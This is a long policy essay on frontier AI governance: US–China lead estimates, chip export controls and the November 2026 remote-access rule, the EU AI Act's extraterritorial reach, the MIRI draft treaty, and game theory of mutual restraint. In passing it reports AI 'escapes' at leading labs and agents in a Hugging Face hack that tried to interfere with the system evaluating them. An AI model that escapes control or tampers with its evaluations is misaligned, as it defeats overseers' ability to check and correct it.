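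These two results have opposing implications for a one-sided rule. If a leader's caution encourages caution in others, the rule does some good abroad. But if followers take more risks than leaders, a rule that puts a careful developer behind could make it less careful too. Players in the game could not harm each other, so the game offers little evidence of how governments or companies would treat a shared catastrophe.

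### Weakest links and best shots

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that some shared goods are only as good as the worst contribution to them. If each family on a low island builds a stretch of sea wall, the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. Other goods depend on the best contribution. When several anti-missile batteries fire at one incoming missile, a single hit is enough. Scott Barrett later applied the distinction to cooperation between countries. Smallpox eradication would have failed if one country had let the virus keep circulating, while one capable country could deflect an asteroid for everybody.

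Keeping a dangerous AI capability out of circulation is a weakest-link problem, like a sea wall that protects only as well as its lowest stretch. If nine developers refuse to publish a model that could help someone make a pathogen and a tenth publishes one, the nine have delayed the danger but achieved little else. But raising one stretch of the wall does not lower the others, so the weakest-link problem can make one-sided caution futile without making it harmful.

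A rule that binds only careful developers is harmful, rather than merely futile, only if rivals speed up in response or if the rule delays something that only the most capable developer can supply. That could be a reliable method for controlling advanced AI, or a tool that finds and repairs software flaws before attackers exploit them, and everyone is worse off if it is delayed. Accidents inside a laboratory fit neither pattern very well, because each developer that takes more care removes some of the danger regardless of what the others do. Gan models accidents in roughly this way.

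### How much lead is there to spend?

By most estimates, America leads China by a few months. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has drafted a treaty to limit AI, puts the lead at about six months. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses a figure of about seven from the research group Epoch AI. On Epoch's capabilities index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

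Other measures make the gap look smaller. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index for 2026 as finding that the gap "has effectively closed", with models from the two countries trading the lead several times since early 2025 and Anthropic's best model 2.7% ahead in March. Epoch's index, by contrast, has an American model at the frontier throughout. The measures disagree partly because they count different things, and a lead of a few percent on a test score may still take months to close. Estimates in months are also uncertain because laboratories release models at intervals. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the answer depends on whether you compare the trailing model with the next frontier model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth trend line.

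Comparisons of released models also omit any models that laboratories have not released. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) therefore includes a delay between internal and public capabilities in its model of the race. If American laboratories hold back stronger models for longer than Chinese laboratories do, the real American lead is longer than seven months.

A seven-month lead would survive a one-month delay, but a twelve-month pause would turn it into a five-month deficit if Chinese developers kept advancing at the same rate. Their progress might slow, though. Abiri cites Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument that pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up with it, and a follower that learns from the leader's models would have less to learn from during a pause. China might also choose to slow down. On the day of Trump's Shenzhen speech,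 President Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement between the two leaders, though "minimum guardrails" could mean very little.

### Abiri's reply

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls the policy of winning first and regulating later the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it fulfils none of its three promises.

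Abiri disputes the idea that a lead in AI would last, arguing that such leads disappear quickly. On Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure. Rivals catch up as costs fall, developers publish their models, and researchers change jobs. This is a good reason not to expect any one breakthrough to stay exclusive. But Epoch's figures suggest that the United States has stayed several months ahead for about three years, as new advantages replaced old ones. A lead of a few months could also matter much more once AI speeds up AI research. In Gan's scenario, the second half of the progression from automated programming to AI that surpasses human scientists takes about three months.

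Avoiding regulation is also supposed to make developers faster, but Abiri argues that good regulation often adds little delay and sometimes saves time. His examples include a British testing scheme for financial products, which cut the average time to authorisation by 40%, and American drug approvals, where median review times fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. These cases show that regulators are faster when they are well run, but not that regulated developers are faster than unregulated ones, which is the comparison that matters in a race.

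His argument about China is stronger. China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, including security assessments, so Trump was wrong if he meant that Chinese developers face no restrictions. One assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. However, the rules also cover political content, and they don't show that China would accept limits on its models' capabilities.

The last promise is security. Abiri says that deregulation removes the tools a country needs to protect itself. Without rules on labelling and disclosure, it is harder to counter fake videos, and without screening and model evaluations, it is harder to keep AI from helping someone make a biological weapon. He also rejects the idea that democracies must be the first to build more advanced systems to make AI safe. A rival could steal or copy the winner's model and strip out its safeguards, and nobody may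 be able to recall a powerful system that turns out to have the wrong goals. This seems right as a case against having no rules. But Abiri says he is not arguing for any particular regulatory approach, and a supporter of the self-defeat view could accept most of his case and still oppose a pause.

### Which rules actually cost speed

Much of the dispute shrinks when the rules are specific. Filing California's incident reports and publishing a safety framework take some of a company's time, but neither requires delaying a training run. Security requirements may slow staff down a bit, but they also protect the lead, because a thief who copies a model's weights gets months of work at once. A country worried about being overtaken should probably want stricter security rules than it has now.

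Tests before release are harder to classify. They can take weeks, or half a year in Baidu's case. Research can continue during them, but a long delay costs revenue and gives competitors a chance to win customers.

Caps and pauses do reduce a developer's lead, because they are meant to slow development. In Gan's scenario, racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The best common rule that delays everyone by no more than a year lowers that to 47%. Requiring every laboratory to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers it to about 54% without limiting speed, even though the laboratories respond by racing faster. The inputs are too speculative for the exact figures to be reliable, and the model ignores what laboratories lose by taking computing power from customers. But the results suggest that some valuable rules need not give anyone the lead.

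The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, is closer to that end of the range. Gan notes that it provides for safety controls and audits but has no penalties and does not address speed. Someone who fears losing to China has little reason to object to it.

### Is the main danger in front or behind?

If the main danger is losing control of the most capable systems, the leading companies matter most, and rules on American companies apply to a large source of the danger. The escapes that regulators were investigating in late 2026 involved OpenAI and Anthropic, though that may partly reflect who gets caught or discloses accidents, as a Chinese laboratory could have had similar ones that nobody reported. A competitor several months behind does not cancel the benefit of the rules, but the case for restraint weakens if it soon reaches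 the same capabilities with worse precautions.

Misuse is different because a criminal needs only a model that is good enough and has no effective safeguards, not the best one available. Epoch AI found that the most capable open-weight models have lagged the closed frontier by four months on average since January 2026. Strict rules for closed models might therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability by only about four months. That delay is useful if defenders spend it fixing software or preparing vaccines. Relaxing the rules on the leading developers would not remove the open models, though it might lead to better defences sooner.

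The self-defeat argument is strongest for people who mainly fear that a rival government will use AI to dominate the world. They would consider being overtaken a disaster even if the rival were careful, so a long one-sided pause looks to them like a very bad bet. But a government with that fear can also try to slow its rival. Days before Trump's speech in Shenzhen, his administration moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips in several other countries, Business Standard reported.

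## The view that national rules can reach abroad through chips, cloud services and markets

The November chip rule reflects a more hopeful view of enforcement abroad. A government that cannot arrest a foreign developer may still control something the developer needs, such as chips, rented computing power or paying customers.

AI hardware suits this approach because few companies can make it. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build. A developer that loses access to these companies cannot easily find replacements.

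Withholding chips can also work where penalties would not deter. A shortage delays a state's military project however little its leaders fear punishment.

### Selling into Europe

The EU AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the provider is based. Most providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it to keep the technical documents and deal with the Commission. Providers of models with "high impact capabilities" have the heaviest duties. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). A Chinese developer that trains a model above this threshold and sells it to customers in Paris has the same duties and risks the same fine as OpenAI.

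The Commission would struggle to collect that fine if the developer kept no money in Europe, so the more believable threat is exclusion from the market. Italy's data protection authority tried something similar under privacy law in January 2025, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek claimed that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the company's app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had published its models' weights, so Italians could still download the models and run them on their own machines.

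Exclusion is a serious threat to a company that sells subscriptions in Europe, but a military laboratory has no European customers to lose.

### Countries that only use AI

Most countries have no frontier developer and no advanced chip industry. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, call them deployer states because their businesses adapt and use models built by others, and argue that they have more power than it seems. A hospital or bank that uses a foreign model is a local organisation, so its regulator can fine it without help from abroad. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer also expect the market for AI applications to have many competitors, which would give companies that follow the rules a reason to take action against rivals that don't.

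Because developers are harder to reach, Hacker and colleagues recommend that deployer states cooperate on technical standards. Under the AI Act, a company that follows recognised standards is presumed to comply with the law. Standards bodies usually give each country's representatives one vote, so a small country may achieve more there than by passing a law that claims to bind foreigners. Hacker and colleagues concede that only a few "regulatory oligarchs" can enforce their own rules abroad.

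There is a good case for using control over market access to regulate how people use AI, but it offers less protection against what happens before a model reaches any customer. A banking regulator in Nairobi could stop Kenyan banks from using an OpenAI model, but this would barely affect how OpenAI tests its agents in California. A country that bans a leading model also gives up the benefits of using it, so the threat of a ban is most believable when there is a good substitute.

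### Export licences and foreign factories

American export controls can reach further because they can still apply to goods after they leave the United States. Their main legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) explains. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, can require a licence to export a listed item, send it on from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within one. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use.

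Deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction. The bureau can also cut a company off from American goods, which might well be fatal to a business that rents out Nvidia chips.

The foreign direct product rule extends American law to certain foreign-made goods if they are made using American technology or software, or in a factory that relies on equipment that is a product of American technology. Almost every advanced chip meets this test, so the rule can cover a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan, even though it is not an American export in the ordinary sense.

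In 2020 the United States used a version of the rule against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. The rule gave American police no authority in Taiwan, but TSMC complied because it depended on American equipment and customers. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, partly because it had also sold its budget phone brand, Honor.

### Blacklisting on suspicion

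The Entity List names foreign companies and people who need a licence to receive American goods, usually because officials consider them a threat to national security. In late November 2026 the bureau added Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over Nvidia chips, and six other companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), a committee drawn from several departments made the decision, citing a "significant risk" of diversion but not stating that any had occurred. The seven companies now need a licence to receive anything covered by American export regulations, and officials will normally refuse it.

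This is a much lower standard of proof than a court would require, so officials can act on secret intelligence but are also more likely to make mistakes. Alibaba, which owns one of the seven companies, called the listing erroneous and said it would pursue legal avenues, according to IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (2026).

A listed company can get around a blacklist by trading through a company that isn't on it. In September 2025 the bureau expanded the restrictions to cover companies at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended the change that November as part of a trade truce with China, and has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

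### Emergency powers over money

Once the president declares a national emergency over a foreign threat, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the US government freeze property and forbid almost any kind of transaction that involves Americans or assets under American jurisdiction. A sanctioned foreign company can lose its American bank accounts, investors and suppliers at once, and most banks elsewhere will avoid it too. Since January 2025, rules under IEEPA have prohibited Americans from making certain investments in Chinese developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

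However, Congress exempted "informational materials" from the law, and federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. A publisher of a model's weights might argue that the exemption covers them too. It's unclear whether a court would agree, because the weights are a file of several hundred gigabytes that people can't read.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

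Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could often rent them. An alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to a 2009 opinion in which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided that providing computing power over a network was not an export, a position it reaffirmed in 2014. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlytek, a blacklisted Chinese AI company, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties.

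The new rule took effect on 19 November. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security issued it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it already applies even though the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

The central provision of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The bureau will judge applications case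 by case. Under American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot avoid the requirement by not asking who will use the computing power.

"Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. A chip's TPP is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. For an Nvidia H100 that is about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, that many H100s would need about a year for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP and more than ten years for one of 10²⁶.

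Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's guide, describes how the rule prevents evasion. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. An American chip is still controlled when it is inside a foreign-made server. If a data centre starts serving a Chinese company after the chips arrive, whoever then holds them may need a licence, even if they had no part in the original sale.

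The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are. The bureau considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

A data centre that was already renting significant computing power to Chinese companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Those restrictions would affect future supplies but not the chips it already has.

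Another provision addresses companies that try to get around the controls by designing their own AI chips and having foreign factories make them. Chip factories and packaging firms must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled, and designers in the affected countries now have fewer ways to rebut that presumption.

Finally, the bureau extends the pressure from companies that break the rules to governments that tolerate evasion. It will watch for such governments and threatens them with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. It may also blacklist the companies involved.

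### A data centre in Johor

Suppose a Malaysian company is building a data centre in Johor, the state next to Singapore, and wants to rent 2,000 H100s to a Chinese AI developer's subsidiary in Singapore. The chips need a licence because they are going to Malaysia and the buyer isn't American. They also need one because of the customer, since 2,000 H100s come to 31.6 million TPP. Renting to the Singapore subsidiary doesn't avoid this requirement, because its ultimate parent is in China.

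These are some variations on the same invented case:

| Owner of the data centre | What the Chinese customer rents | Licence needed because of Malaysia? | Licence needed because of the customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian | 2,000 H100s to train models | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysian | 700 H100s to train models | Yes | No, 11.1 million TPP is below the threshold |
| American | 2,000 H100s to train models | No, if it files monthly reports | Yes |
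| Malaysian | 2,000 H100s only to recommend products to shoppers | Yes | No, subject to reporting |

The Malaysian company might try renting out 700 chips in each of two buildings. If the buildings share work over a network, the rule counts their chips together, and the total is again above the threshold. If they don't share work, each building seems to stay below it. That could be a serious gap for running models, because a company can send different users' requests to different sites. The gap matters less for training, which works best when the chips are closely connected.

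If the operator got its chips by lying about the customer, American officials would need Malaysia's permission to inspect the site. But they could stop further shipments, blacklist the operator and prosecute anyone involved who travelled to the United States.

### What the host country pays

Malaysia has so far cooperated. Within days, its trade minister told data centre operators to comply with the new rule, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). After the Megaspeed listing, the government moved to advise operators not to host the blacklisted companies, lease them space or provide them services. One of these companies, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix, had operated Nvidia chips in Johor on behalf of Alibaba, according to a New York Times report cited in Tan's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*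 (2026).

This evidence supports the view that a supplier can enforce rules abroad without police. But it is early and consists mostly of official statements, which don't establish how many Chinese customers have lost access.

Malaysia has strong reasons to cooperate, because data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Its reliance on this investment also makes Washington's rule harmful. Before the rule was published, bankers told Teoh (2026), for *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, that about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stalled. A former project manager whom Mustaffa interviewed expected that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in South-east Asia might never be built.

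Some governments will cooperate only up to a point. Malaysia has asked Washington to clarify how the rule treats data centre services to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said, "We do not enforce America's export controls", although Singapore helps with American checks and investigates breaches of its own laws. The exemption for American companies probably makes cooperation harder to defend, since a Malaysian operator has to apply for a licence while a nearby American competitor only has to file reports.

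Close allies have refused to go along with American export controls before. In 1982 President Reagan extended them to European companies supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France told their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan lifted the controls within five months. Later administrations have offered allies more in return for cooperation. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* describes exemptions for countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that adopt matching controls.

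China may also retaliate. Its Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after the bureau released the rule, but did not specify any, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

### Making cloud companies check their customers

The idea of using cloud companies as enforcers is older than the November rule. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed that companies renting out large amounts of compute should verify their customers' identities, keep records and report the biggest training runs. These companies could also cut off customers who broke the rules. They could do much of this without reading customers' code, because they already know how many chips each customer is renting and for how long.

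Governments have adopted parts of this approach. In January 2024 the Commerce Department used emergency powers to propose that American cloud companies identify foreign customers and report certain training runs, but it had not finalised the rule when the administration changed a year later. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the bill would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled technology over the internet. After the House vote, it still needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

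The bill would fill a gap left by the November rule. That rule applies when somebody supplies chips to a data centre abroad, so it appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes remote access as one of the easiest ways around the limits on physical exports, and notes that the bill is aimed at computing power inside the United States.

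The November rule requires data centres to investigate their customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. The checks concern nationality, but Heim and colleagues also wanted them to cover dangerous models. A careful Chinese laboratory can be refused computing power, while a reckless developer headquartered in Dubai gets as much as it can pay for. The bureau could bring the rule closer to what Heim and colleagues wanted by attaching safety conditions to its licences.

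### Certifying whole countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a more ambitious scheme, in which an international organisation would set minimum standards for regulating civilian AI and certify countries whose governments enforced them. Members would refuse to import goods that relied on AI from uncertified countries, or to export AI chips to those countries. The organisation would not have to inspect companies itself, because each government would supervise its own developers. Governments would have a reason to do this properly, since the whole country would lose trade if they failed.

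The plan's main attraction is that it relies on enforcement jurisdiction countries already have. However, it needs the countries that matter most to join first. If the United States stayed out, the others could hardly threaten to withhold American chips. The import ban also looks difficult to apply, since a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used a forbidden model to design a car part.

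Governments have not created such an organisation. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was similar in one respect, because it sorted countries into three tiers with different access to chips. But the tiers mostly reflected how far the US government trusted each country rather than how well that country regulated AI. The government never enforced the rule, and the November rule formally repealed it, including its controls on exporting the weights of advanced closed models.

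### Selling China the chips directly

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. The Commerce Department changed its licensing policy the following month and has since granted some licences. The H200 has more memory than the H100 and about the same processing performance.

Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips stay dependent on its software, and that Huawei loses customers it needs in order to improve. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the policy increases China's supply of high-end chips and its ability to build better frontier models, and creates problems for enforcement.

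Both arguments have some merit, because the United States can threaten to withhold only what China still wants to buy. But the sales make the November rule harder to justify to Malaysia, because Washington is asking Malaysian companies to give up Chinese customers unless they get a licence, while it licenses an American company to sell comparable chips to China itself.

### Does China need American chips?

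The controls have not stopped Chinese chipmaking. In September 2023 Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone turned out to contain a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* notes that this was well beyond the controls' 14- to 16-nanometre limit. It also says that American officials underestimated how far developers could get by combining large numbers of weaker chips, which is inefficient but works.

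But Huawei had been cut off from TSMC for three years by then, and SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips without the ASML machines that make them cheaper to produce. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money.

It is hard to say how much the controls have encouraged China to build its own chip industry. Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, long before the controls on AI chips, so it would have wanted independence anyway. But the controls give Huawei Chinese customers who might otherwise have bought better chips from Nvidia. The controls will most likely slow Chinese AI for some years and leave the United States with less leverage afterwards.

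### If capable models need less compute

Caputo warns that a rule that counts only training compute may miss some of the most capable systems, even if the controls on hardware work perfectly. Both the AI Act's threshold and the export controls are based on the assumption that better models come mainly from larger initial training runs, known as pretraining. In early 2025, he saw signs that the returns from larger runs were shrinking and that developers were making progress in other ways, such as having models reason for longer before answering.

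Training also gets more efficient. Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, the compute needed falls tenfold in about 27 months. The 760 H100s that would need a year for a 10²⁵ FLOP run could then match its result in under six weeks, without crossing the November rule's threshold.

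But controlling chips is still useful when models reason for longer, because reasoning also takes computing power. The November rule is based on how much capacity a customer rents, whether for training models or running them, so it is better suited to this change than a limit on training FLOP. Caputo similarly suggests that regulators monitor the compute used to run models, along with data and new algorithms. Regulators can also lower a threshold, though each reduction covers more ordinary businesses and gives licensing officials more work.

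No plausible threshold would be low enough to cover a criminal group altering an open-weight model. A single server with eight H100s has about 1% of the computing power at which the November rule applies.

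## The view that a treaty with inspections and penalties is needed

Supporters of a treaty want limits that bind both American and Chinese developers, whereas export controls restrain only the Chinese ones. A treaty could also give inspectors the permission that the *Lotus* principle requires for them to work in another country. With the right terms, it would let American inspectors into a data centre outside Beijing and Chinese inspectors into one in Texas.

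MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is an unusually detailed draft treaty. Its 15 articles are meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until researchers know how to do it safely. Scher and colleagues think learning how could take decades, and they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable.

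They want the United States and China to lead because neither can do much alone. If the United States stopped by itself, a Chinese company would soon catch up. They estimate that if both countries stopped but ignored everyone else, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. But together the two might be able to bring nearly all other countries into the treaty or contain them, because a country would have to build its own chip industry from scratch if both refused to supply it with chips.

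Supporters most often cite the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) as a precedent. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an AI version called the Secure Chips Agreement, which would build on today's export controls, and an agency to monitor each country's domestic rules. The NPT has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea left, and all four have nuclear weapons. The world has survived these failures, but Scher and colleagues think it might not survive one superintelligence built outside their treaty.

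### What the MIRI draft would limit

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| New training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of a pre-treaty model, above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Training run between 10²² FLOP and the ban | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | No restriction |
| Cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

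The ban on new training starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. Between 50 and 100 models had passed that level by mid-2025. People could keep running those models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale without an exemption.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the cluster limit would affect very few hobbyists. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Governments would have 120 days to find every larger cluster and move it to a declared facility, though the owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely.

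These limits would soon fail if training kept getting about three times more efficient each year. After four years at that rate, 16 hidden chips could do in nine days what would have taken them two years at the start. The draft therefore also restricts research into better general-purpose training methods, training across many small sites, and faster AI chips. Governments would track where researchers in these fields work, and American and Chinese officials would interview them. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

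The research ban is probably the weakest part of the plan. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a completely different approach to AI. Counting chips would not reveal them.

### Two governments with vetoes

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. Each could also veto decisions by the technical body that runs inspections and adjusts the thresholds. It is hard to imagine either government joining on other terms, but the vetoes would make the treaty much weaker against its two most important members.

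If American officials suspected a secret training site in China, for example, they could ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at 24 hours' notice. The council would have to approve it by consensus, so China could block the inspection, as well as any finding that it had broken the treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council votes to stop it. The MIRI draft would be stronger if it copied that rule, though the United States and China might then refuse to sign.

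Against everyone else the draft has a long ladder of measures:

| Step | Measures | Who can take it |
|---|---|---|
| Inducement | Access to AI chips and permission to use them under monitoring | Members, for other members |
| Denial | No AI chips or chipmaking equipment for outsiders, as a rule | All members |
| Dispute process | Formal complaint, with an explanation due within five days | Any member |
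| Council action | More monitoring, surrender of hardware, a call for sanctions | The United States and China together |
| Outside pressure | Trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans, an appeal to the UN Security Council | Any member |
| Disruption | Cyber-sabotage, seizure of chips, military attack | Any member with credible evidence |

A member would normally have to try peaceful pressure before attacking, and to state publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. The council would review the attack afterwards. Members would promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression, but that promise would not bind a state outside the treaty, because under the law of treaties an agreement cannot impose obligations on a state that has not accepted them. The inducements are therefore more important than their place as the first step suggests, since a government that joins to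 get chips also consents to inspection.

### Is restraint rational?

Law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Root (2026) is more pessimistic in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In the first version of his model, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for both countries to sabotage each other.

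An invented example shows how both conclusions can follow from reasonable assumptions. Each government either keeps to a limit or races, and the numbers are the payoffs to one of them:

| | Other government keeps the limit | Other government races |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the limit | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 5 | 2 |

Each government does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets 2, although each would get 4 if both held back. Root starts from this game, the prisoner's dilemma.

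Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 3, perhaps because the winner might lose control of what it builds. The game becomes a stag hunt, which is how Babic and Wong (2026) see competition between the United States and China. Two hunters can catch a stag if they cooperate, but each can catch a rabbit alone. If q is the probability that the other government keeps the limit, restraint pays when

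4q > 3q + 2(1 − q),

which means that q must be above two-thirds. Restraint is then rational, but only for a government that is fairly confident about its rival.

Inspections and penalties can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each side does best by cooperating if the other does. If a government's payoff from racing alone is 5, a 50% chance of being caught and losing 4 lowers the expected payoff to 3. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), Martin and Kelly argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Their case for restraint probably depends on this, because a state that expects cheating to go undetected has little reason to hold back.

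The penalty needed also depends on what leaders believe about AI. A leader who thinks that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world might value winning alone at 50. The expected penalty would then have to exceed 46, and trade sanctions would be far too weak. A leader who expects superintelligence to kill everyone would need no penalty. Scher and colleagues are counting on more leaders coming to share that fear, and concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

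### Agreeing on when to brake

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes a pact that would require much less agreement and would not rely on goodwill. Washington and Beijing would choose in advance a set of warning signs and the development steps each would slow or pause if those signs appeared. The signs could include AI doing much more AI research by itself, attempts by models to manipulate their tests, or an unusual jump in a developer's use of computing power. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but she wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that compliance is in each country's interest.

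*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty with compulsory audits of models, security and company governance, and an international network of AI safety institutes that could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

Conditional pacts should be easier to sign because they let development continue for now. The main disagreement with MIRI is over whether warnings would come early enough. Scher and colleagues think nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop a dangerous ability, so they would set low limits immediately. A pact like Wagman's also needs honest reporting of what happens inside laboratories, because satellites can show a rival a new data centre but not a model tampering with its evaluation.

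Some of Wagman's warning signs may already have appeared. She notes that the agents in the Hugging Face hack tried to interfere with the system evaluating them, and that Amodei has said AI-assisted AI development is accelerating. No agreement specified what either government had to do in response.

The MIRI draft also has this problem, because it concentrates on training. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that running the models of the time would probably not speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They warned that once models could automate much of AI research, a treaty would also have to control how people ran them, which would require more invasive monitoring. Governments that started negotiating now would probably need tougher terms than the draft contains.

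In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that the warnings from company leaders demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Lawyers would have a lot of work to do, because the MIRI draft leaves the precise definition of an AI chip, the methods for monitoring factories and much else to annexes that nobody has written.

The United States and China have at least begun to discuss AI, which was one of the subjects of Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026 (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the two countries use their AI dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures. The MIRI plan also starts modestly, with hotlines and advance notice of large training runs, and introduces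 the training ban only later.

### Why states keep their promises

Scholars have long disagreed about how much a treaty needs penalties. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that governments usually intend to keep the treaties they sign. They attributed most breaches to ambiguous wording, a lack of money or officials, or the time it takes to change an economy. Penalties do little to fix these problems, so the two recommended openness, help interpreting the rules and technical assistance.

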